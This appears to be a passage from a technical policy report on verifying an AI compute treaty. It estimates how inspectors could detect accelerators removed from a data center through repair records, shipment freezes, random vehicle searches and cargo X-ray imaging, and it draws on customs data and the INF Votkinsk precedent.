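There is little published data on how many accelerators operators replace. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024, when a cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, equivalent to 6.1% of the GPUs per year if every fault were permanent, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a set of compiled notes. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* gives about 9%, close to the rate when memory faults are also counted (calculation). Both figures are probably too high for replacements, since some of these GPUs would have worked again after a reset.

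Newer data covers smaller or older fleets. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, but only eight device replacements, one of them a GPU. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith say that a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day in a fleet of over 10,000 GPUs. That would mean ten a day at the example site (calculation), but they give the rate as an illustration, not a measurement.

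The table applies these rates to the example site. All its figures are calculations, and the 5% row is a working assumption.

| Assumption | Accelerators leaving per year | Per day | Days of repair traffic equal to 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 a year (*DumpsterCluster*) | about 780 | 2 | about 470 |
| 5% a year | 5,000 | 14 | 73 |
| 6.1% a year (Llama 3, faulty GPUs) | 6,100 | 17 | 60 |
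| 9% a year (Llama 3, with memory faults) | 9,000 | 25 | 41 |
| 5% a year, each fault sending out a whole eight-accelerator server | 40,000 | 110 | 9 |
| 2% to 5% of servers a month, all sent out whole (IBM's rates) | 24,000 to 60,000 | 66 to 164 | 6 to 15 |

The last two rows show that the size of the returned unit matters as much as the failure rate. If technicians ship only the faulty accelerator, the example site sends out an average of 35 kg of packed accelerators a day (calculation). If the repair contract requires the whole server to go back, seven working accelerators leave with every broken one, and lawful returns could hide a much larger removal. A treaty could require technicians to remove the faulty part on site where the hardware allows it.

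If 5% of accelerators leave for repair each year, about 27 leave in 48 hours (calculation), so a state that began moving 1,000 after receiving notice of an inspection couldn't plausibly describe them as returns. With no inspection under way, it could double its declared returns and move 1,000 accelerators in about two and a half months, and each day's shipment would look ordinary. Inspectors are more likely to detect false returns by adding up a year's records than by searching trucks.

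An honest operator's returns can also rise suddenly. Nvidia paid $80 million in warranty claims in the second quarter of 2025 and $511 million in the fourth, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). These sums cover gaming cards as well as AI accelerators, and they depend on the cost of each repair. They should also be read with some caution because Warranty Week puts Nvidia's warranty reserve at $8.22 billion, far above the $2.81 billion in OpenCapital's *Current Liabilities*, though OpenCapital may count only the part due within a year. Still, if claims can rise this fast, inspectors should ask the manufacturer about faulty batches before they treat a surge in returns as evidence of cheating. New models can also have early problems. Meta's training-failure rate on a new AMD accelerator has more than halved from its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware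 Diversity* (2026).

Returned hardware may also leave in batches. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair times at a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 newly released accelerators depended largely on the outside vendor's servicing schedule. A site might therefore send out nothing for a week and then a pallet of a hundred units.

Operators keep spare capacity to cover these delays. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% more GPUs than their work requires. *AIReSim* (2026) presents a simulator that estimates how many spares a cluster needs at a given failure rate and recovery time. At the example site, 5% is 5,000 accelerators. Some spares run in the halls alongside the rest, but any boxed in a storeroom are easier to remove because nobody has to disconnect or pack them. Inspectors drawing up a baseline inventory should therefore start with the storeroom.

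### Replacing a generation

According to Kittelson, a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC found that 44% of organisations replace their servers every three years or sooner. The survey covered servers in general. For accelerators, *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* gives a useful life of two to three years in the most advanced training, although many companies spread the cost over five or six years.

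Accelerators too old for frontier training can still do other work. In a blog post, Goedecke cites the head of Amazon Web Services, who claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020. He also cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Operators who keep hardware this long may rarely clear out a whole site, but inspectors would find a removal hardest to notice during a clear-out.

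| How the example site replaces its hardware | Old accelerators leaving per day (calculation) | Days of lawful traffic equal to 1,000 accelerators (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over five years | 55 | 18 |
| Evenly over three years | 91 | 11 |
| All at once, in three months | about 1,100 | less than 1 |

During a three-month replacement, the old hardware would fill 9 to 16 trucks a week, compared with about 70 heavy vehicles leaving in a normal week (calculation). The number of trucks would not stand out, and many of them would lawfully be full of accelerators. Inspectors could therefore no longer treat a load of servers as suspicious and would have to establish where each load was going.

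Hardware that leaves a site often goes to a disposal company that wipes the data, resells working equipment, strips the rest for parts and recycles what remains. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* reports that equipment replacement by large cloud companies now drives growth in this business, and describes an established market of brokers for used GPUs. A truck could therefore carry accelerators to an undeclared data center under a genuine sale contract. The technical body that approves transfers under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could ask the buyer to show the hardware after it arrives.

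### What the paperwork can prove

A lawful shipment produces several records. For a faulty accelerator, the first is the operator's repair ticket. Sun and colleagues describe tickets that identify the GPU, the type of fault and the time it occurred. The manufacturer or server vendor then issues a return authorisation, often called an RMA, for a particular item, normally identified by its serial number. The manifest, or consignment note, names the sender, recipient, carrier and contents. If the truck crosses a border, customs will have an export declaration. Throughout, the operator's asset records should show where each item is and whether it is in use, in storage or gone.

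| Document | Who issues it | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Repair ticket | Operator | Error logs from before the repair |
| Return authorisation | Manufacturer or server vendor | The vendor's own copy, and the replacement that arrives |
| Manifest | Sender and carrier | The carrier's tracking data and the recipient's receipt |
| Asset record | Operator | The baseline inventory |
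| Sale or recycling certificate | Buyer or disposal company | The hardware at its destination |

An inspector at the gate can quickly check that the papers exist and agree with each other, but their agreement is weak evidence if the inspected state controls everyone who wrote them. The return authorisation may be the strongest document, because the manufacturer may be a foreign company with no reason to help falsify it. If an American manufacturer has no record of a return from a Chinese site, the shipment needs explaining. If the manufacturer is also Chinese, the state could pressure it as well as the operator, and the authorisation would be little stronger as evidence than the operator's own ticket.

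Error logs can help inspectors judge whether a returned accelerator was really faulty. ByteDance collects data such as temperature, power and memory errors from each GPU every minute, and some faults show signs many hours before the repair ticket, so a genuine return often has a history of such signs. Inspectors could choose a few returned accelerators and ask for their logs. Some faults come without warning, so a missing history would not prove a false return. Operators would want to remove details of customers' work from the logs first.

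In Victoria, where the Melbourne site lies, vehicles that exceed the standard size or weight also need a permit. An ordinary truck can carry a dozen racks without one, so permits would help inspectors only with prefabricated halls and similar loads.

### Freezing outbound hardware

Freezing outbound shipments of computing hardware during an inspection would leave inspectors far fewer papers to check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, the freeze could last 204 hours (eight and a half days) from the notice, with 120 hours until access and 84 hours of inspection. At a failure rate of 5% a year, about 116 faulty accelerators would accumulate in that time. Packed, they would weigh about 290 kg (calculation) and fit on one or two pallets.

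The operator could keep repairing machines, because the freeze would apply only to outbound hardware and replacement parts could still arrive. The freeze would be more disruptive if the manufacturer refused to send a replacement until it had the faulty part. In the worst case, with no spares on site, each fault would idle a whole eight-accelerator server, and about 930 accelerators, or 0.9% of the site, would be idle by the end of the freeze (calculation). Spare capacity of 5% would be several times what is needed to cover this, so a freeze in a normal week should not break the rule against hampering the site.

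A freeze during a generation change would be much more expensive. In a three-month replacement, about 130 old racks would have left in those eight and a half days (calculation). They would instead stay in the halls or block the loading area, delaying installation of the new racks. A rival could time its request to cause this delay. The treaty could reduce this risk by allowing shipments that the operator had declared before the notice to continue, if inspectors watched the loading and the recipient confirmed delivery.

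A freeze on hardware would not reduce the number of trucks, and inspectors would still need to establish that none carried accelerators. At the rates for the Melbourne site, about 85 heavy vehicles and 1,460 light ones would leave in eight and a half days (calculation). If the operator postponed half its ordinary freight, inspectors would have about five trucks a day to check. The operator could postpone fuel deliveries and waste collection only for a limited time, and could not delay ambulances.

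Declaring shipments in advance would reduce the work of checking them, with or without a challenge inspection. The example site could send out its faulty accelerators once a week, on a declared day, in a single shipment of about 96 weighing 240 kg (calculation). Inspectors could watch the packing in person or by camera, and any accelerator that left on another day would be a violation. Some returns would wait up to a week longer. The operator would also have to disclose how often its hardware fails, which companies seldom publish and a supplier's competitors would like to know. Inspectors could keep the individual declarations confidential and share only the yearly totals with other governments.

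## How likely is a search of departing vehicles to find the hardware?

Shipping papers describe what the sender claims to have loaded. To find out what is in a truck, inspectors have to open it, as customs officers do every day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account of the American routine in *Land Ports of Entry* (2019).

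### The steps of a search

Before a truck brings cargo into the United States, its carrier must send customs an electronic manifest, including the cargo's weight, at least an hour before the truck arrives. Officers use the manifest to choose trucks for closer examination. At the crossing, an officer checks the papers and questions the driver. If the officer still has doubts, the truck goes to secondary inspection, where officers may use dogs or X-rays or have the cargo unloaded.

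At a data center gate, the inspectors would stop the truck, film it, and record the number plate, the time and the driver. They would then compare the manifest with the shipments the operator had announced, and an hour's notice would help here too. Next, they would open the load space, and could end the search there only if the trailer was empty. Otherwise, site workers would unload and open the crates that the inspectors chose. Finally, the inspectors would compare the contents with the manifest, item by item.

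The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable (paragraph 45) and not to record facts clearly unrelated to the suspected violation (paragraph 44). An inspector who opened a crate of network switches would therefore record only that it held no accelerators, then close it.

### Time, staff and queues

A physical examination takes up to 120 minutes and cargo imaging about eight, according to customs data in Opportimes' *Reviews at U.S. Customs* (2025). In two hours, inspectors could spend ten minutes on each of the 12 racks in a full truck, or two minutes on each of 60 pallets of servers. If the truck held 8,000 packed accelerators, they would have less than a second for each (calculation). They could check every rack or server, but only a sample of small boxes.

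Fully searching the ten heavy trucks a day estimated for a site like the example site would take 20 hours a day. One team working around the clock could just manage this, but the average truck would wait about five hours. A second team would cut the average wait to about a quarter of an hour. These waits come from standard queueing formulas, assuming that trucks arrive at random through the day and each search takes the full two hours. Two teams would need eight inspectors if site workers did the unloading and each team had two inspectors per 12-hour shift.

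Construction sites are busier. The warehouse on the Melbourne land, used here as an example of a busy gate, sends out about 90 heavy vehicles on a weekday. At two hours per search, searching all of them would take 180 hours a day and at least eight teams. Searching one in five would take 36 hours, which two teams could cover (calculation). Truckers may wait hours at borders at peak times, according to the Dallas Fed, but a data center operator would probably call such a delay unreasonable.

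Cars are quicker to search. The US military's design rules for its gates, *Unified Facilities Criteria 4-022-01* (2005), estimate that guards can fully inspect 20 to 120 vehicles per lane per hour, typically 60. At the typical rate, one lane could handle the example site's 172 departing light vehicles in about three hours. If half of them left in one hour at a shift change, the last driver would wait about 25 minutes at the typical rate, or more than three hours at the slowest (calculation). A new edition replaced these rules in 2017, and searching for a book-sized object may take longer than the inspections they describe.

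The same rules estimate that putting two or more guards on a lane raises its capacity by up to 50%, so a second guard adds more capacity in a second lane. They also cite a study in which guards searched about one vehicle in 30 without moving it off the road. The searches took up 27 minutes of every hour, and doing them off the road would have raised the flow from 321 to 584 vehicles an hour. A construction site with a large workforce would likewise need a separate search bay to keep traffic moving.

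### The arithmetic of random searches

When inspectors cannot search every truck, they can choose some at random. Suppose they search a fraction *f* of the trucks, and a search of a truck carrying hardware finds it with probability *s*. The chance of catching any one such truck is then *fs*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *fs*. If *k* trucks carry hardware, inspectors miss all of them with probability (1 − *fs*)^*k*. The detection probability, the chance of catching at least one, is therefore:

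1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*

With *f* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, the chance of catching at least one truck is 18% if there is one and about 86% if there are ten (calculation). On average, between four and five trucks would get away before the inspectors caught one. Those trucks would carry about 2,200 accelerators in servers or 3,900 in racks (calculation), and either number could exceed the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues many times over.

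The chance of detection is the same 86% whether ten trucks leave in one night or over a year, provided inspectors are at the gate throughout. But a challenge inspection lasts only days, so if the removal is slow, most of the trucks would leave when nobody was searching. Removing the hardware in bulk during an inspection would give inspectors many chances to find it, and the unusually busy gate would give them a reason to search a larger share of vehicles. A state that moves one truck a month can also stop as soon as it suspects that inspectors are coming.

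Spreading hardware thinly over many trucks during an inspection does little to help the state avoid detection, and can make detection more likely. A thousand packed accelerators would take up about eight of a truck's 60 pallet positions. If inspectors opened ten pallets at random, they would find hardware 79% of the time in a truck carrying all eight, but only 17% of the time in a truck carrying one. If the state put one pallet in each of eight trucks and inspectors searched every truck, they would have a 77% chance of finding hardware in at least one, almost the same as for the single truck. If they searched one truck in five, the chance would be 24%, compared with 16% for the single truck (calculation).

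These figures all assume that each search has an independent chance of finding the hardware. That requires that the inspected state cannot predict which trucks will be searched, so inspectors should decide at random as each truck reaches the barrier, even if the search bay is occupied. The assumption also fails if one weakness defeats every search. Suppose there is an even chance that the state can pack hardware in a way inspectors never detect, and that otherwise *s* is 0.9. The average *s* is then 0.45, and at *f* = 0.2 the formula gives 61% for ten trucks. The true figure is 43%, because half the time no number of searches would find the hardware (calculation).

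### Success rates in practice

The value of 0.9 for *s* is an assumption, and there appears to be no published success rate for physical searches of trucks. US customs comes closest to measuring one, but for cars. A computer picks a random sample of cars that officers have already cleared, and these are then searched fully. Customs uses the violations found to estimate how many officers miss. It then divides the number of major violations that officers intercepted by the estimated total to get an interception rate. GAO had to leave the rate out of its public report because the government considers it sensitive.

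Customs decided against extending these audits to trucks. Officials told GAO that the sample would have to be large because violations are rarer in commercial vehicles, and that the longer searches would hurt trade. Violations would be even rarer under an AI treaty, where a real removal might happen once in many years, so inspectors would have to hide retired servers in test trucks and record how many the searchers found.

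Seizure totals cannot replace such tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* notes that there are no comprehensive data on the drugs that get through. Guards who screen visitors at US federal buildings found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years, but according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), they missed about half of what testers carried in.

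GAO investigators ran 27 of those tests at 14 buildings. Each time they tried to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and the guards found the item in 14 of the tests. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, got a similar result in 488 tests between 2020 and 2023. In earlier tests that GAO reported in 2010, guards found the item in 18 of 53 attempts. The 14 buildings were not a representative sample. The Federal Protective Service recorded the cause of more than 80% of failures only as "human factor", so there is little information about why guards missed the items.

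Bag searches at an entrance are a poor model for truck searches. A server is much larger than a can of pepper spray, and a guard who screens visitors all day is less alert than an inspector who has come to find one kind of object. So an *s* of 0.5 is probably pessimistic for racks and servers, though it may be fair for small parts. The table shows the detection probability for removals from the example site at both values. All the figures are calculated, and they count only trucks that leave while inspectors are at the gate.

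| Removal | Trucks | 1 in 5 searched, *s* = 0.9 | 1 in 5 searched, *s* = 0.5 | All searched, *s* = 0.9 | All searched, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators in racks | 2 | 33% | 19% | 99% | 75% |
| 1,000 in servers | 3 | 45% | 27% | over 99% | 88% |
| 5,000 in racks | 6 | 70% | 47% | over 99% | 98% |
| 5,000 in servers | 11 | 89% | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5,000 as single accelerators | 1 | 18% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
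| All 100,000 as single accelerators | 13 | 92% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

Searching every truck raises the chance of finding hardware more than searching each truck more thoroughly. This is practical at an operating site with ten trucks a day, so random selection is mainly useful during construction.

### What makes a search fail

Managed access can reduce *s* to zero. If a state is allowed to refuse to open some trucks, it will refuse to open the ones carrying hardware, however skilled the inspectors are. The simplest remedy is a rule that any truck the inspectors are not allowed to open must go back inside the perimeter until the inspection ends. Negotiators could also borrow from paragraph 48(g) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can, in exceptional cases, limit access to certain parts of a site to individual inspectors. One inspector could look at a sensitive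 load and report only whether it contained accelerators.

Commercial carriers often seal their cargo. The Dallas Fed describes faster border lanes for trusted shippers whose containers are sealed. Inspectors can't place the same trust in a seal applied at a suspected data center, because the people who closed the container work for the suspect. According to the customs broker USA Customs Clearance, customs officers may break a seal or unload the whole container, and reload it if everything is in order. Treaty inspectors could do the same, then fit their own seal and sign the papers so that the carrier can explain the change to its customer. Parcel trucks that collect from several firms are more awkward to search, because they also carry cargo belonging to people with no part in the dispute. The site could send its parcels out in its own van and hand them to the carrier outside the perimeter.

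To search construction waste, inspectors would have to tip out a skip full of rubble, which takes space and protective equipment, and few would do it thoroughly twenty times a day. It is easier to watch workers fill the skip, or to keep the waste on site until the inspection is over. Watching also works for ordinary cargo. An inspector who has seen an empty trailer and watched every item go in doesn't need to search it at the gate, only to make sure that nobody opens it on the way. But the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps exit monitoring in a band outside the perimeter, so an AI treaty would have to go further and give inspectors a place at the loading dock.

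Taking hardware apart lowers the chance of detection more than any other change in the table. If 5,000 accelerators are removed and inspectors search one truck in five, the chance falls from 89% to 18%, even if each search is as effective for loose parts as for racks. Searches for loose parts may well be less effective, because a rack is easy to recognize, but an untrained inspector could mistake a loose accelerator for another electronic part. Photographs and dimensions of each model would help. Freezing all outbound computing hardware would help more, because inspectors would not have to tell accelerators from network cards.

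### Private cars and single accelerators

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts departing private cars, so *f* and the detection probability are both zero for them, whether one car carries accelerators or fifty do. Random checks would largely close this gap for a removal of fifty car loads, or 5% of the example site. If inspectors searched one car in five, they would stop about 34 a day, which would take one lane roughly half an hour. The probability of detecting at least one of fifty loaded cars would be over 99% at *s* = 0.5, and 87% if a search succeeded only one time in five. For a single loaded car at *s* = 0.5, it would be 10% (calculation). One car can easily carry more than the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so random car checks cannot enforce that limit.

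Someone on foot can carry one accelerator in a bag, and the tests at federal buildings match this case more closely. If guards opened every bag and found the accelerator half the time, an average of one accelerator would get out before they made their first catch (calculation). A state that moved hardware this way would have to rely on many employees, and the first one caught would expose the state.

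That calculation assumes the guards want to find something. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that GAO investigators carried a prohibited multi-tool into 30 Veterans Affairs medical sites and no one detected it. Only two of the sites had metal detectors. One was switched off, and officers did not act when the other sounded. Guards employed by a suspected site would have more reason to ignore an alarm. Inspectors should therefore choose which bags the guards open and watch them do it.

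A treaty could replace the exemption for cars with a rule that anyone who drives onto the site during an inspection must first agree to a random check on the way out. The driver would open the boot and any large bags, and the inspector would look without touching anything. The treaty could also limit the check to containers large enough to hold an accelerator, which would exclude wallets and phones. Guards at American military bases may already check departing vehicles at high alert levels, according to the Unified Facilities Criteria.

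## What would cargo imaging show?

Physical searches take hours, and under managed access the inspected state can refuse to open a truck. A scanner can show the inside of a closed trailer within minutes. In the 2024 fiscal year, US customs scanned about 98% of rail cars, 15% of arriving commercial trucks, 2% of sea containers and 1% of passenger vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to GAO, officers check the images for possible contraband or hidden people and examine doubtful vehicles more closely. Inspectors at a data center would be looking for objects much larger than a packet of drugs, at least if the hardware left as racks or servers.

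### How a scanner makes an image

A cargo scanner sends a thin, fan-shaped beam of X-rays through the vehicle to a column of detectors on the far side. As the vehicle moves past, a computer joins the successive slices into a picture. Some machines use gamma rays from a radioactive source instead, and the picture forms in the same way. The detectors measure the transparency *T*, the fraction of the radiation that gets through. For radiation of a single energy:

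*T* = e^(−*μλ*)

Here *λ* is the area density, the mass the beam crosses per square centimetre. The coefficient *μ* depends on the material and the energy of the radiation. More mass in the beam's path makes the image darker.

A single-energy image gives only the total density along one direction, as *A Curve-based Material Recognition Method in MeV Dual-energy X-ray Imaging System* (2014) explains, so one thick box can look like two thinner ones, one behind the other. Computed tomography reconstructs objects in three dimensions, but the same paper notes that complexity and price had limited its use for cargo.

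Manufacturers rate a scanner by how much steel its X-rays can penetrate, usually the thickest plate behind which a viewer can still make out a test object. Rapiscan Systems' *Eagle P25* reaches 235 millimetres with X-rays of up to 2.5 million electronvolts (MeV), more than ten times the energy of a typical hospital X-ray. Astrophysics' *HXP-FreightScan* reaches 320 millimetres. Both figures are advertised maximums, and images near the limit are poor.

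The detail an X-ray image can show depends on its pixel size. The machine that American inspectors used at the Votkinsk missile plant had pixels of 7.2 millimetres, according to the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the 1989 agreement on how to carry out INF inspections. Current scanners probably have smaller pixels, so estimates based on 7.2 millimetres are cautious.

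Some scanners also estimate what an object is made of by measuring it at two energies. X-rays in this range interact with matter in three main ways, which depend differently on the atomic number *Z*. Photoelectric absorption matters most at low energies and rises very steeply with *Z*. Compton scattering, in which photons bounce off electrons, dominates at intermediate energies and hardly depends on the material. Pair production, in which a photon turns into an electron and a positron, matters most at high energies and rises with *Z*, but less steeply than photoelectric absorption. The transparencies measured at the two energies give two equations with two unknowns, the area density and the atomic number, and a computer looks up the pair of values that fits both.

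*Fundamental limitations of dual energy X-ray scanners* (Lalor and Danagoulian, 2023) shows that the lookup can fail because a thick piece of a light material and a thin piece of a heavy one can produce exactly the same two readings. Even a noise-free scanner could not tell them apart.

Backscatter machines scan from one side and collect the X-rays that bounce back, so light materials such as plastic, food and people look bright, while most metals look dark. The beam gets through little more than thin sheet metal, so the method suits cars and vans better than full trailers. An AI accelerator in a car boot might appear as a dark shape against its brighter packaging. In a full truck, inspectors would see little beyond the outer layer of cargo.

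### A rack, a server and a boxed accelerator

All the figures in the table are calculated from the transparency formula for the three products described at the start, without their packaging. They assume that the mass is evenly spread and that *μ* is 0.04 square centimetres per gram, which is about right for common metals at 2 MeV. Real hardware has dense and empty patches, and a real beam contains many energies.

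| Object in the beam | Area density (g/cm²) | Equivalent steel (mm) | Radiation that gets through | Size in 7.2 mm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card, flat side to the beam | 4 | 5 | 85% | 38 × 15 |
| DGX B200 server, from the side | 36 | 46 | 24% | 125 × 61 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, from the side | 57 | 72 | 10% | 149 × 311 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, from the front | 101 | 129 | 2% | 83 × 311 |
| Two such racks, one behind the other, from the front | 202 | 258 | 0.03% | 83 × 311 |

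Both scanners should be able to penetrate any one of these objects. Two racks, one behind the other across a trailer, exceed the rating of the Eagle P25 but not that of the HXP-FreightScan, and would appear on the Eagle as a tall black block. A treaty should therefore let inspectors open any load too dark to read, because few lawful shipments from a data center are that dense. Large batteries and transformers are exceptions, and the operator could declare them beforehand.

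A rack should be fairly easy to recognise. The GB200 rack holds 18 trays of accelerators and nine trays of network switches, each about 4.4 centimetres high, or six pixels in the image. From the side, the trays should appear as regular horizontal bands, with denser bands where the power supplies are. The cold plates, metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips, should show as darker patches at the same position in every tray.

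Each of the eight accelerators in a DGX B200 server has a tall metal heat sink. The gaps between the fins are too narrow for 7.2-millimetre pixels to resolve, so each heat sink would look like a solid grey block. Several of these blocks would overlap in a side view, but from above they would form a much more distinctive regular grid. A scanner with a second, vertical beam would therefore be worth the extra cost at a site full of these servers.

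One boxed accelerator would appear as a faint patch, 38 pixels by 15, because it blocks about 15% of the radiation reaching it. An inspector might notice it in an otherwise empty van, but in a truck carrying mixed metal parts it would be one of many such patches. A pallet of a hundred would show a repeating pattern, but so would a pallet of boxed network cards or power supplies, so inspectors would have to open it to find out what it held.

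### Ordinary servers, broken ones and replicas

Most ordinary servers are flat boxes 4 to 9 centimetres high with one or two processors, so a viewer could hardly mistake one for a 44-centimetre accelerator server. Other data center equipment is closer in size. A large storage enclosure weighs about as much as an accelerator server, but its disk drives should appear as many small, identical blocks. Servers that take accelerators as plug-in cards are the hardest to identify, because the same chassis may hold other kinds of card.

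Dual-energy scanning would probably add little here. Server parts consist largely of steel, copper and aluminium, and copper (*Z* = 29) is very close to iron (*Z* = 26). For the 6 and 4 MeV pair of energies common in commercial systems, Lalor and Danagoulian find that another material can exactly imitate iron at any area density below 28 g/cm². The threshold falls to 16 g/cm² for 10 and 4 MeV and to 9 g/cm² for 10 and 6 MeV. An H100 card lying flat has an area density of 4 g/cm², below all three thresholds. A whole server is above them, but it is a mixture of materials, and the atomic number measured for a mixture usually falls between those of its components. These results come from theory and simulation. Lalor and Danagoulian call for experiments on commercial machines, and say that careful filtering of the beam could reduce the problem for materials such as iron. They also propose a better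 way to calculate area density and atomic number in *Atomic number estimation of dual energy cargo radiographs* (2023).

Refinements of this kind would not make the chip itself visible, because it is less than a millimetre thick and adds about 0.2 g/cm², which removes under 1% of the radiation (calculation). The image shows the cooling, casing and wiring around it. A scanner therefore cannot show whether an accelerator works, so a faulty unit going back for repair looks the same as a good one leaving under false papers. It also could not distinguish a real server from a careful replica with the same metal parts. An empty casing would stand out, so scanning arriving trucks would at least make dummy servers more expensive to produce.

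All of this is calculated from dimensions and physics, not taken from scans of AI hardware. A customs service could check most of it in a day with its own scanner, a truck and a few retired servers. It could also measure how often officers mistake storage enclosures for accelerator servers, which cannot be calculated.

### Speed, staff and dose

Astrophysics advertises scanning up to 160 trucks an hour, with drivers staying in their vehicles. At that speed, scanning the example site's ten heavy trucks a day would take about four minutes (calculation). In the customs data cited earlier, a whole imaging examination, including an officer's review of the image, takes about eight minutes. The Congressional Research Service notes that faster scanners produce more images for officers to review, so image review soon limits how many trucks can be inspected.

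Scanning a truck is much quicker than searching it, even if the scan takes eight minutes. Suppose a scan flags 90% of the trucks that carry hardware and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and a search of a flagged truck finds the hardware 90% of the time. At the busy gate with 90 trucks a day, scanning every truck would take 12 hours and searching the four or five false alarms would take another nine. One team working around the clock could do both. A truck carrying hardware would have an 81% chance of being caught, compared with 18% if two teams searched one truck in five at random. If the scan and the search each succeeded only half the time, the chances would be 25% and 10% (calculation). The 90% and 5% are assumptions, since nobody has measured these rates for servers.

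At an operating site with ten trucks a day, inspectors can open every truck. A scanner is still useful for loads that the state refuses to open, trailers that would take hours to unload, and spaces that can't be seen from the rear doors.

Customs agencies cannot supply the missing detection rate. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that US customs had not defined all the key performance measures for its large scanners. US customs reports how much of the time the scanners are working, which does not measure how much contraband officers miss.

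Either the HXP-FreightScan or Rapiscan's Eagle P25 would probably fit into the 50-metre band that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows outside the perimeter, provided the approach road leaves space for a queue. The HXP-FreightScan is 3.2 metres long, with an opening 3.75 metres wide and 5 metres high, and Rapiscan advertises a small exclusion zone (the area people must keep clear of) for the Eagle P25.

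Radiation dose limits the scanning of vehicles with people on board. The 1989 agreement capped the Votkinsk machine's output at 780 rads a minute at one metre. At that rate, the wall of a railcar three metres away, moving through the beam at 18 centimetres a second, would receive a little under 1 milligray per scan (calculation). That is about the annual dose limit that many countries set for a member of the public, so nobody could ride through such a beam. Drive-through machines have to deliver far less to the cab. Drivers at a data center could also get out and walk round the scanner, which would avoid an argument about safety.

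The inspected state might also object that X-rays damage electronics. Commercial chips generally withstand doses thousands of times higher than that of a cargo scan, but negotiators should settle the point with a joint test before the treaty takes effect.

### Software that reads the images

Software could do a first pass over the hundreds of similar images, which are tedious to read. Recent research on automated detection concentrates on luggage and parcels. *OneFocus* (2026) presents 52,124 X-ray images with written descriptions, covering 28 kinds of contraband such as knives, bullets and handcuffs, from airports, subway stations and parcel depots. *XSeg* (2026) has 98,644 images in which annotators outlined 295,932 objects. Neither collection consists of truck scans, so detection rates measured on them would not apply at a data center gate.

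Part of the reason is that only X-rays of several MeV get through a loaded truck, and dual-energy measurements separate materials poorly at those energies. Luggage scanners work below about 1 MeV, where the separation is good, and they colour the image by material. A program that has learned to rely on those colours would lose much of the information it uses. Even among luggage scanners, *XSeg* attributes programs' poor performance on new images to inconsistent colours across existing datasets and to sparse annotation. A treaty could avoid inconsistent colours by using one scanner model everywhere. The American and Soviet negotiators went further and listed the equipment at Votkinsk by manufacturer and model number.

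Other difficulties would be smaller at a data center than at an airport. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) describes poor contrast and objects packed tightly on top of one another, but crates of servers travel on pallets in neat rows. *STING-BEE* (2025) notes that conventional detectors cannot recognise threats outside the categories they trained on. This is a serious weakness in a search for weapons, which vary widely, but an AI treaty would cover a few dozen products at a time. Someone would have to add each new generation to the list, and a state's own accelerators would be missing unless the state supplied samples.

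General AI models that accept images might need less training. *STING-BEE* tested three of them on two baggage scans. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed the threats in both, including a blade and a 3D-printed gun, and LLaVA-NeXT misidentified the scans as medical images. The test used only two scans and models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about what current models could do.

Detecting a rack in a cargo image is probably more like detecting a car in a container than a gun in a suitcase, because racks and cars are both big, metallic and much the same from one example to the next. Drugs are a worse comparison, since they have no fixed shape and often resemble the goods around them. But a car has distinctive parts such as wheels and an engine, while a server is a rectangular box full of electronics, like most of the other equipment that leaves a data center. Software would probably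 find most racks, but it might also flag so many network switches and storage units that inspectors would stop trusting it.

Training images for detection software would not be hard to make. *OneFocus* fills gaps in its collection with synthetic scans of heavily overlapping objects, made with a method based on X-ray physics. Developers could similarly insert scans of a few real racks and servers into images of ordinary truckloads. Inspectors would need real trucks to test the software. If it found the hardware in all of 300 test loads, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of such loads (calculation). This would not apply to loads that someone had arranged to defeat the software.

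### X-rays at the Votkinsk missile plant

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the Soviet Union to keep assembling the longer-range SS-25 at Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars, in canisters of similar size and weight, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history of these inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Inspectors could open canisters only eight times a year, so the United States built CargoScan, an X-ray system with a beam of up to 9 MeV, to check the rest. The 20-centimetre difference in second-stage length came to about 28 pixels in its images (calculation).

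The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors to have an X-ray picture of a whole modern missile, so the *Memorandum of Agreement* limited the image to a window. The window covered 307 centimetres along the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, and extended 69.5 centimetres on either side of the missile's centre line. Its length was about a fifth of that of a missile the size of the SS-20 (calculation), just enough to show both ends of the stage.

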